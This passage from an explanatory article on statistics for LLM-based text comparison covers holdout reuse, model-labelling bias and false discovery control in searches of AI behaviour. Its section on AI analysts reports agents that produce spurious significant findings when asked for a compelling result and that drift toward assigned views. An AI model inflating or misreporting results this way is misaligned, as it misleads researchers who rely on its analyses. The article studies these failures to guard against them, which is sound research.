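| New methods | 2.10 and 1.72 | 0.01 | 2.14 and 1.48 |
| Microeconomic context | 0.55 and 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.55 and 0.38 |
| Financial markets and time series | 0.34 and 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.28 and 1.00 |
| Networks and auctions | 0.34 and 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.31 and 0.41 |

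Modarressi and colleagues call the first four differences significant, but the third is not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With a Bonferroni correction for five themes, only the difference in causal effects is clearly significant. The third theme also shows why human scoring matters. Gemini had described group A as more concerned with microeconomic contexts and gave it higher scores on that theme, but the human scores were higher for the other group. For the three themes with smaller p-values, the gaps between the groups were larger in Gemini's scores than in the human scores, as with the verifier that Zhong and colleagues used.

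A regression on the human theme scores predicted the group with 85% accuracy, which gives a completeness of 14/15, or 93%. When Gemini's scores were used for the held-out abstracts, completeness fell to 67%. A topic model, an older method that groups words that tend to occur together, reached only 13%. But with 100 held-out abstracts, each correct prediction adds nearly 7 points of completeness, so the 93% and 67% results differ by only four correct predictions.

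The measure also depends on how well the model predicts from the full texts. If a newer model guessed the groups with 95% accuracy, the completeness of the same themes would fall from 93% to 58%. A high value means the themes capture most of what one model could detect, which may be less than the whole difference.

### The price of splitting

Testing on fewer texts reduces power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect using all the texts has only a 51% chance using half of them. The loss is much smaller when texts are plentiful. In a study of 113,424 complaints about financial companies, Egami and colleagues used only 10% for discovery, which makes standard errors about 5% larger than they would be with all the complaints.

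The themes also depend on the split, since other training texts might have suggested other themes. Egami and colleagues accept this, pointing out that two research teams may notice different things in the same data. This dependence doesn't invalidate the test of any particular theme, but the analyst should fix the split in advance rather than try several and report the best one.

Cross-fitting uses all the data by swapping the two halves, so that each serves once for discovery and once for testing. It works well when the quantity of interest is fixed beforehand. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018), a preprint of the same paper, gives two reasons why it doesn't work for themes that people discover. Researchers who have read one half can't forget it when they turn to the other. The two halves may also lead to different codebooks, with "deport" in one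 and "deport after a prison sentence" in the other, so there is no single effect to average.

The first objection doesn't apply to a fully automatic system that starts afresh on each half. An analyst can test the themes found in each half on the other half and allow each list a family-wise error rate of 2.5%, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. This lets the analyst test more themes, but each test still uses only half the texts.

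Repeated splits are more useful for the overall test, because its null hypothesis is the same each time. The analyst can run the test on many random splits and double the median p-value. The doubled median is 0.05 or lower only if at least half the p-values are 0.025 or lower. If the groups don't differ, each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of being that low, so on average at most 2.5% of them are. This means that at least half of them will be that low at most 5% of the time. The result no longer depends on a single split, although doubling the p-value reduces power somewhat.

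### Keeping related texts together

Held-out texts are a fair test only if they are independent of the training texts. Fong and Grimmer studied how Democrats, Republicans and independents rated Donald Trump's tweets, with three ratings per tweet. They used two-thirds of the data for training and one-third for testing, and split it by tweet, so all three ratings of a tweet were in the same part.

Each author's texts should also be kept together in one part of the split. Otherwise a theme that comes from one or a few people can reappear in the held-out part and look confirmed, as mentions of North Dakota could in the speeches from Congress.

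The overall test is even more vulnerable. When comparing two drugs, a language model might recognise a patient by their style or medical history and infer the drug from that patient's labelled reports. It could then guess the groups very accurately even if the drugs had identical effects. To prevent this, the doctor should keep all of a patient's reports in the same part of the split, and shuffle the drug labels by patient rather than by report when calculating the p-value. If an experiment assigns treatments to whole schools or villages, the data should be split and the labels shuffled by school or village.

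Near-duplicates, such as reposts and form letters, can also leak information between the halves. If a text occurs five times, a random split into halves puts copies in both 94% of the time. An analyst should therefore look for near-duplicates before splitting and keep each group of them in the same half.

### Held-out data wears out

The protection weakens when analysts reuse the held-out data and choose their next step based on the results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show this with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 cases each. Every case had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen at random, independently of them, so no method could truly predict the label with more than 50% accuracy.

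The simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The combination's accuracy was over 63% on the same held-out set but about 50% on fresh data.

In a given set, a worthless variable has a 15.9% chance of a correlation with the label more than one standard error above zero, and the same chance of one that far below. About 10,000 × 2 × 0.159² ≈ 500 variables therefore pass the check by luck. Each appears to predict the held-out labels with only about 50.6% accuracy, but combining all 500 gives an apparent accuracy of 63%. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which averages over several splits, would not prevent this if the analyst used the same data to select the variables and to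 evaluate the result.

An analyst comparing corpora could easily make the same error by checking thousands of features on held-out texts, keeping those that pass, and then reporting how well they jointly identify the corpus on those same texts. Modarressi and colleagues avoided it by fitting their regression on the training half and not using held-out results to select themes.

Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout", in which an algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the analyst and the held-out data. A query can be anything that gives each text a score from 0 to 1, such as whether a hypothesis identifies its group correctly. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

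1. It calculates the average score in the training part and in the held-out part.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the training result held up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

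The analyst therefore learns little about chance patterns in the held-out texts and can't adapt hypotheses to them. In the simulation with random labels, a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false result. In another simulation, where 20 variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good way to predict it.

The formal guarantee is much less practical for text. Suppose an analyst runs 100 queries with a budget of ten, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The theorem then requires about 14 million held-out texts. Using fresh texts for each query would take about 415 per query, or 41,500 in total. With these settings, the reusable holdout needs less data only above about 30,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their simulations used lower ones.

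### Models that revise their hypotheses

A language model that proposes a hypothesis, receives its score on the held-out data and then proposes another reuses that data in the same way. In the experiment with simulated treatments that had no effect, models that received the p-value after each of ten rounds produced about twice as many false positives as they should have.

One solution, proposed in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), is to give only yes-or-no answers about the held-out texts, whereas the reusable holdout also releases numerical estimates. Dwork and colleagues prove a bound for such systems by counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose a model proposes up to ten hypotheses, is told only whether each one passed, and stops at the first success. Every answer before that is "no", so the model proposes the same hypotheses as it would if each were rejected without checking the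 held-out texts. A Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 therefore keeps the chance of a false success to at most 5%.

If the model continues after a success, different answers can lead it to different hypotheses. Ten rounds allow up to 1,023 hypotheses, so the same argument requires a threshold of about 0.00005. If the model sees scores with three decimal places, three rounds allow about a billion sequences of scores, and the bound becomes useless. Showing the model the held-out texts it got wrong reveals even more information. The analyst should then test the final hypothesis on texts the model has never used, or collect new texts for each round if possible.

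These rules work only if analysts follow them, and readers can't see how often someone looked at the held-out data. Modarressi and colleagues therefore suggest that a third party keep that data. The analyst explores the training data freely, adjusts the prompts and commits to a list of themes. The third party then releases the held-out data and certifies the result. The overall test needs an extra step because the model has to read the held-out texts to guess their groups. The third party can release the texts without their group labels, record the model's guesses, and then reveal the labels.

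## How the choice of model and prompt changes the finding

Sealing the held-out data stops an analyst from testing a theme on the texts that suggested it. The analyst still has to choose a model to label the texts, a prompt for the model and a rule for what counts as a difference. Each choice can change the result, and seeing some of the data may influence these choices without the analyst noticing.

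### One test that stands for many

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains how such choices raise the error rate even when a researcher runs only one test. In its example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions concern health care, and Republicans to do better when they concern the military. The researcher can reason that men are more ideological if the pattern appears only among men, or that women may be more sensitive to context if it appears only among women. Either way, the researcher tests the group where the pattern appeared and honestly reports a single test.

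Suppose the doctor comparing two drugs does something similar, testing for paranoia only in the sex that shows the larger gap. Each drug has equal numbers of reports from men and women. If the drugs don't differ for either sex, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice what it should be. Correcting for the number of tests can't fix this, because the doctor ran only one. Gelman (2016) therefore argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value requires knowing which analyses the researcher would have done if the data had been different.

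A comparison of corpora has many such forks:

| Choice | Options that an analyst could defend |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | Keep or drop near-duplicates, very short texts and quoted passages |
| Unit of text | Sentence, document or author |
| Proposer's prompt | Ask about topic, tone or any difference, with or without the analyst's goal |
| Texts shown to the proposer | Ten or 100, chosen at random or as typical examples |
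| Labelling model | Any of a dozen models, given one text at a time or several |
| Threshold | p below 0.05 or 0.001, a correction for multiple tests, a minimum gap |
| Findings shown | All of them, the ten largest or the ones that make sense |

With seven choices and three options for each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible analyses. Many will give similar answers, but a choice that looks trivial can matter. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably always no. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every review right when it received them one at a time, but when it received them in batches of ten, it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-generated, depending on the other settings.

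Published descriptions often leave out choices of this kind. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce a study of survey data. The study's text didn't explain four decisions about building the sample, such as how to treat a code for "no answer". The agents had to guess, and the number of respondents in their analyses varied by up to about 1,000.

### Thirty-seven labelling tasks and 18 models

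Among these choices, the labelling model has the best-measured effect. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Joachim Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels from 21 published social science studies. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

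Baumann and colleagues then divided each dataset into two groups, sometimes at random and sometimes by a feature of the texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they tested whether a label was more common in one group, first with the human labels and then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an error whenever the two tests led to different conclusions at the 5% level.

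| Labels from | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they showed one. The overall risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion if the two kinds of hypothesis are equally common.

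Missed differences were the most common error for every model. Larger models missed far fewer, but they did not produce fewer false positives. The false positive rate was 26% for both the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and between 26% and 33% for all 18 models. This may be because more consistent labels make a test more sensitive to the model's biases as well as to real differences.

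When few hypotheses are true, a 26% false positive rate can make most findings false. In the earlier example of 1,000 features with 50 real differences, GPT-4o's error rates would give about 250 false findings and 34 findings about features that really differ, two of them in the wrong direction. About 88% of the reported differences would be false, compared with 54% when chance is the only source of error.

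These rates are calculated with the human labels as the truth, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference. Some datasets had only a few hundred texts, so some "false positives" may be real differences that there were too few human labels to detect. An estimate from human labels and a nearly identical one from model labels can also fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. Baumann and colleagues checked for this and found that the two estimates differed significantly from each other in 58–66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so the threshold alone doesn't explain most of the errors.

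The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones should label more accurately, but accuracy was a poor guide to whether a conclusion was right. In one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among the human annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion either. Switching from the worst prompt to the best changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points on average. After controlling for accuracy, following general advice about prompts, such as including examples, had almost no effect on the risk.

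### Producing a result on purpose

A dishonest researcher can try many models and prompts and report only the combination that gives the desired answer. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination gave a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. A researcher who used only the seven best models, which a reviewer would be unlikely to question, could still get false positives for 70% of the hypotheses.

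Every combination of model and prompt labels the same texts, so if the models made no errors, every combination would give the same answer. Almost every hypothesis also had a combination that gave the right answer, so a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether the researcher chose it honestly. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every combination they tried.

### Why a stricter threshold does not help

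If a model wrongly applies a label more often in one corpus than in the other, the labels will show a difference that the texts do not have, as in the airline breakfast example. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this false difference, even when the model is very accurate.

Suppose 10% of the reports on each drug mention paranoia. A model recognises 90% of these, but also wrongly accepts 2% of the other reports on drug A and 1% of those on drug B. It labels more than 97% of the reports correctly for both drugs. The shares that it finds are

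drug A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

drug B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%

The false gap is 0.9 percentage points, and its typical p-value depends on the number of reports:

| Reports per drug | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 50,000 | 0.000003 |
| 100,000 | 0.00000000004 |

With about 38,000 reports per drug, the false gap typically remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 hypotheses. Correcting for a million hypotheses raises the number of reports needed to only about 68,000 per drug. Choosing a stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger corpus cancels its effect.

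### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the texts and leave out the model's labels. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. With only 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–38% when researchers relied on model labels or simply mixed them with human ones. But a small sample misses many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%.

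Two well-known methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, use human labels to correct the model's results rather than replace them. Both use the same idea as the corrected gap in the previous section. Neither assumes anything about the kinds of errors the model makes.

In the example with 100,000 reports per drug, correcting the estimate with 500 human labels per drug removes the false gap on average, but raises the standard error from 0.14 to about 1.0 percentage points. That is still about half the standard error from using the human labels alone.

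A less accurate model helps less. For a feature that occurs in 10% of texts, the simple correction becomes noisier than human labels alone once the model mislabels more than about 9% of texts. More advanced versions reduce this problem by giving a poor model less weight. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) improves precision by using the model's probability for each label rather than just its top choice.

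Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice between false positives and missed differences. One correction method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the correction methods missed a larger share of the real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between the two kinds of error.

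Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method for when good human labels are unavailable. At least three models label every text, and the analyst estimates their error rates from how often they agree. For a yes-or-no label, three models can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the true share of texts with the feature and two error rates for each model. Two models would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

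This works only if the models make their mistakes independently. If two models both mistake ordinary worry for paranoia, the method can treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by allowing errors to depend on measured properties of the text, such as its difficulty, and they recommend using models from different families. With more than three models, the analyst can partly test the assumption. Treating the majority vote as the truth does not solve the problem, because the majority can be wrong more often in one corpus than in the other.

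None of these corrections stops a researcher from trying several models and reporting the best result. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection either, because the researcher can secretly run an existing model before registering a plan. Thomas and colleagues suggest committing to a prompt, settings and a test, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that the researcher can't tune the prompt to the model.

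They tested this on the peer reviews and on 100 pairs of food diaries. For each pair, a model had to judge which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. They tried 11 sets of prompts and settings on 20 models, and called a result "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacked results for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test that Thomas and colleagues had preregistered, it failed to reproduce six of seven.

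The diary result provides less evidence about deliberate tuning than these figures suggest. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. In the published results, about a quarter of all combinations reached 53%, and hacked results carried over to the next model at almost the same rate, 27%. A setting that succeeded on one model therefore had almost no advantage on the next, as the protocol is designed to ensure. But only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, the level needed for significance at 5% in a one-sided test, so the experiment contains few strong false results for the protocol to block.

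The average wait for a new model was a modest 14.5 days. The greater limitation is that a new model can have the same bias as the old one. To protect against both tuning and bias, a researcher needs human labels as well as a commitment made in advance.

### AI analysts who disagree about the same data

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses of three datasets by AI agents using four models. The datasets concerned red cards in football, the speed of programmers who used AI, and how television news relates to political views. The agents were told what quantity to estimate but chose their own methods. On the television news dataset, some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one.

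The prompt also affected how often the agents supported the hypothesis. The support rate was 34 to 66 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset, when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible than when the prompt encouraged the agents to hunt for supporting results. A second model reviewed every analysis and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those from agents told to look for support. This narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

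Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect in that study. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect when they gave agents opposing views on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, but those with pro-immigration views tended to find positive effects and those with anti-immigration views negative ones. The average gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

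The amount of searching may explain why the two studies differ. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly the same results. Their results moved apart as they decided what to try next, and moved further apart when they chose their final result. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence against immigration, while another saw almost the same estimate and decided it needed further adjustment.

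Reviewers could rarely detect this from the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and at least two of three human experts found none in 78% of a sample. Each choice was defensible, but the reviewers couldn't see the 99 other models the agent had tried.

Agents can also report effects in data that contain none. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*) gave four leading agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. They reported significant p-values 54% to 98% of the time.

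These studies used tables of numbers rather than corpora, but an agent that compares corpora has at least as many choices. It can also repeat its whole search without remembering the previous one, which a human analyst can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues use this repeatability to build a corrected test, which is valid in large samples if the agent selects its analyses in a stable way. Miao and colleagues instead run many agents to estimate how unusual a reported result is compared with the results of other reasonable analyses.

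Label shuffling is a simpler check for corpora. The analyst shuffles the texts between the two corpora, has a fresh agent repeat everything from cleaning to the choice of findings, and records its strongest result. If the agent follows the same instructions each time and can't recognise the true labels, comparing the real result with the shuffled ones gives a valid p-value for the whole search. One of Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68. At that price, 99 shuffled runs would cost about $166 and allow a p-value as low as 0.01. The check accounts for every choice the agent makes, including those nobody thought to list, but not for a bias in how the agent labels the texts.

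## Controlling false discoveries when new text can be generated

An analyst with a fixed collection of speeches or patient reports has to split a limited supply of text between finding hypotheses and testing them. Someone studying an AI model can generate more text, so each hypothesis can be tested on its own fresh sample, and the main constraint is the cost of the queries. But an agent that tests dozens of hypotheses will still confirm some false ones by chance, even if it tests each one on fresh text.

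Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalised this kind of search as "behaviour discovery". It aims to find patterns in a model's behaviour, not just striking examples. One rude answer proves that a model can be rude, but not that it is ruder to some users than to others.

### Recipes in English and French

One of their tasks is to find dishes for which Gemini 3.5 Flash writes a shorter recipe in English than in French, which is unusual for this model. An agent (a language model that plans and runs its own queries) proposes a category, such as slow-simmered dishes. It then requests English and French recipes for the same dishes and counts the words. The null hypothesis is that the English recipe is shorter in at most 10% of pairs.

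This is much like comparing a corpus of English recipes with a corpus of French ones. Using the same dishes for both languages also avoids the problem with national parks, where the two parties represented different places. The main difference is that the texts don't exist until the agent requests them. The record of congressional speeches about farming is fixed, whereas the agent chooses which "slow-simmered dishes" to ask for and how to word the requests. Madras and colleagues therefore warn that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in another way.

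They used five tasks, two with text and three with images:

| Task | What the agent looks for | Suggested baseline | Target model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes with shorter recipes in English than in French | 10% of pairs | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 900 |
| Hedging | Disputed topics on which answers contain no hedging words | 33% of answers | GPT-4o mini | 600 |
| Cats | Prompts that produce orange cats without mentioning a colour | 20% of images | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |
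| Handedness | Activities for which the model rarely draws left-handed people | 10% of images | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns that the model completes as a mirror image unusually well or badly | 90% correct | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 400 |

The agent could also compare two kinds of prompt. In one pattern that held up, prompts describing a gentle cat produced more orange cats than prompts describing an aggressive cat.

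### Five searches without a statistical test

Madras and colleagues first measured five methods that rely on a language model's judgement or on raw percentages:

- Self-report asks the target model to describe its own behaviour and turns the answers into hypotheses. It sends no test queries.
- Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over a fixed list of categories and bases one hypothesis on each category's results.
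- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but draws at least two answers to each prompt. The agent then writes hypotheses from all the answers together.
- Adaptive red teaming sends small batches of unusual or adversarial prompts, and the agent reads each batch of answers before writing the next.
- The investigator agent keeps a log of every prompt and answer, which it uses both to plan further queries and to write its hypotheses.

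The table gives their average false discovery rates.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Madras and colleagues summarise the rates over all tasks as between 0.4 and 1, but the results for single tasks range from 0.08 to 1.00.

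Self-report did worst on the text tasks. Like the chatbots that invented differences between identical survey responses, it makes plausible claims without examining any data. One run produced the claim that the image model GPT-image-2 would complete fewer than 90% of dense or fragmented patterns correctly, but the model completed 99 of 100. The investigator agent does examine data, yet it made a similar false claim about half-hidden Chinese characters, of which the model completed 95 of 100 correctly.

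The false discovery rate (FDR) also depended on which model was used as the agent. In the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the investigator agent had a lower FDR with Gemini (0.19) than with Claude (0.45). A low FDR for one combination of method and model is therefore weak evidence that another combination will have a low FDR.

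### Estimating the rate without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so Madras and colleagues estimated the rates by replication. For each reported pattern, a new agent that hadn't seen the search wrote 100 fresh queries, ran them and calculated a p-value. The simplest estimate counts a pattern as false if this p-value is above 0.05. Their main estimate uses a method from Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*:

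estimated share of false discoveries = (number of p-values above 0.5) / (0.5 × number of discoveries)

Real patterns should produce small p-values, while the p-values of false ones are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of the false ones lie above 0.5, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the total number of false discoveries. Suppose eight discoveries have replication p-values of 0.0001, 0.003, 0.02, 0.09, 0.30, 0.62, 0.81 and 0.97. Three are above 0.5, so an estimated six of the eight, or 75%, are false. The simpler count gives 5/8, or 63%.

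Low power distorts both estimates. If a kind of prompt produces orange cats 24% of the time, against a baseline of 20%, the pattern is real, but 100 images give a p-value below 0.05 only about 20% of the time. If every reported pattern were like this one, the true FDR would be zero. The simple count would put it at about 80%, and Storey's method at about 34%, because some real patterns also get p-values above 0.5. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) explains that Storey's estimate is usually too high unless real effects never produce p-values above 0.5. Madras and colleagues call the estimator unbiased when the p-values of false patterns are evenly spread, but that condition is not quite enough.

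Badly wrong claims also bias the estimated FDR upward. If the claim is that a model fails more than 10% of the time, but it actually fails 1% of the time, the p-value is nearly always close to 1. *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values* (2025) notes that such p-values arise naturally in one-sided tests. Storey's method counts each of these claims twice, so a list with four real patterns and four badly wrong ones gets an estimate of 100%. This probably happened in the hedging task, where repeated-sample probing reported 7.5 patterns per run with an estimated FDR of 1.00. On average, 1.1 of the 7.5 still passed the replication test, about three times as many as expected by chance if all of them were false.

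For very short lists, the estimate can instead be too low. If a run reports a single false pattern, its p-value is above 0.5 half the time, so the formula gives 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Madras and colleagues cap the estimate at 1, so the average is 0.5 instead of 1. The estimator in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) adds one to the count of large p-values, which prevents the underestimate but makes the estimate for any short list very high.

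An unclear hypothesis can make a real pattern look false. Suppose an agent reports that GPT-4o mini "often" answers questions about nutrition without hedging, because it does so 40% of the time and the baseline is 33%. The replication instructions give 50% as a possible baseline. Against that baseline, 40 unhedged answers out of 100 give a p-value of 0.98, so Storey's method counts the pattern as two false discoveries. The instructions also call for test cases designed to disprove the claim. These may be less typical than the prompts in the original search, so a pattern that holds for ordinary requests could fail on them.

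The same models ran the search and the replication, so both may also contain the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter less for recipes and hedging, where a program counts the words, than for images that a model has to judge. The true rates for the five methods may well be somewhat lower than those in the table. But the simple count, which doesn't double anything, also gives averages of 0.38 to 0.84 for text and 0.49 to 0.62 for images.

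### E-values and the e-BH rule

Madras and colleagues use e-values to reduce these rates. Like a p-value, an e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, but larger e-values mean stronger evidence. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the amount you end up with after a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, and the chance of ending up with $50 or more is at most 1 in 50.

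A tester can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, 0.01 gives 5, and 0.0001 gives 50. If p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average e-value is exactly 1.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. For K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, the tester sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k for which

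e-value at rank k ≥ K / (α × k)

The tester then reports the top k hypotheses. Suppose the tester has examined five kinds of dish and wants an FDR of at most 10%. The thresholds are 50/k:

| Dishes | p-value | e-value | e-BH threshold | e-BH | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stews | 0.00004 | 79 | 50 | report | report |
| Cakes | 0.0005 | 22.4 | 25 | report | report |
| Salads | 0.0008 | 17.7 | 16.7 | report | report |
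| Breads | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 | – | report |
| Sauces | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | – | – |

Salads are the lowest-ranked dish to pass their threshold, so the tester reports them and the two dishes ranked above them, stews and cakes. Cakes are included even though they miss their own threshold, which can also happen with Benjamini–Hochberg.

The e-BH guarantee holds however the hypotheses depend on one another. Suppose the rule tests K hypotheses and reports R of them. Each reported hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these e-values, and each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α.

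The last step uses only the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which is true even if the e-values depend on each other. This is useful for an agent that tests overlapping ideas, such as stews, soups and slow-simmered dishes. With p-values, the corresponding proof involves how often a false hypothesis gets a small p-value when the list is also long, which dependence can change.

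If the e-values are just converted p-values, though, the tester loses power in exchange for this robustness. In the example, e-BH drops breads. Even Benjamini and Yekutieli's version of Benjamini–Hochberg, which also controls the FDR under any dependence, would keep them. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the FDR of e-BH is often far below its target, so it makes fewer real discoveries than it could.

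One remedy, which Wang and Ramdas call boosting, uses the gaps between the thresholds. In this example, an e-value of 24 has no more effect than one of 16.7, so the proof allows for larger e-values. If the tester knows how the e-values behave when the null hypothesis is true, they can multiply all of them by the largest constant the proof allows. For these five dishes the constant is about 5.1, which raises the e-value for breads from 5 to 25 and puts them back on the list. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) proves that another improvement, closed e-BH, never reports fewer hypotheses than the unboosted rule and often reports more, with the same guarantee.

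### Adding e-BH to existing searches

Madras and colleagues added boosted e-BH to each of the five search methods. The search uses half of the query budget to propose a limited number of patterns. The system divides the other half equally among these patterns and tests each one on new queries. For example, if a recipe search with a budget of 900 queries proposes eight patterns, each gets about 56 new queries. The system then converts the resulting p-values to e-values and applies e-BH with a target of 10%.

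| Method with e-BH | FDR, text | FDR, images | True discoveries lost, text | True discoveries lost, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.01 | 0.19 | 51% | 33% |
| Uniform probing | 0.02 | 0.07 | 75% | 35% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 33% | 46% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.00 | 0.10 | 17% | 27% |
| Investigator agent | 0.02 | 0.10 | 24% | 33% |

The rates fell to about 10% or less in nearly every row. Storey's method may underestimate these rates because e-BH leaves only a few patterns per run. However, the simple count also gives averages of at most 9% for text, though 8–17% for images.

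The clearest exceptions were in the handedness task, where the estimated FDR was 0.29 for self-report, 0.21 for adaptive red teaming, 0.20 for repeated-sample probing and 0.17 for the investigator agent. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too vague to test properly. If a hypothesis is interpreted one way in the first test and another way in the replication, the two tests check different claims, and e-BH may correctly accept one while the replication rejects the other.

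On average, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries with e-BH than without it, for the same total number of queries. A discovery counts as true here if the pattern passed the replication test, which about 5% of false patterns also pass, so some of the lost discoveries were false. Much of the loss comes from using half the queries for testing and requiring strong evidence.

Some of it may be avoidable. Each pattern in this design has its own new queries, so the p-values should be independent once the search is over. Benjamini–Hochberg would then also control the FDR, and Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH typically isn't more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg when the e-values come from p-values. E-values are more useful when an agent decides from early results whether to test a hypothesis further.

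### DISCO

The tester can multiply the e-value from a new batch of queries by the earlier ones. Suppose three batches give p-values of 0.04, 0.1 and 0.02. With κ = 0.5, the e-values are 2.5, 1.6 and 3.5, and their product is about 14. This product is a valid e-value even if the tester decides after each batch whether to continue. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH still controls the FDR when the decision to stop depends on the data.

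Madras and colleagues use this in a method called DISCO, short for Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes. It works in rounds:

1. A selector, which is a language model, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
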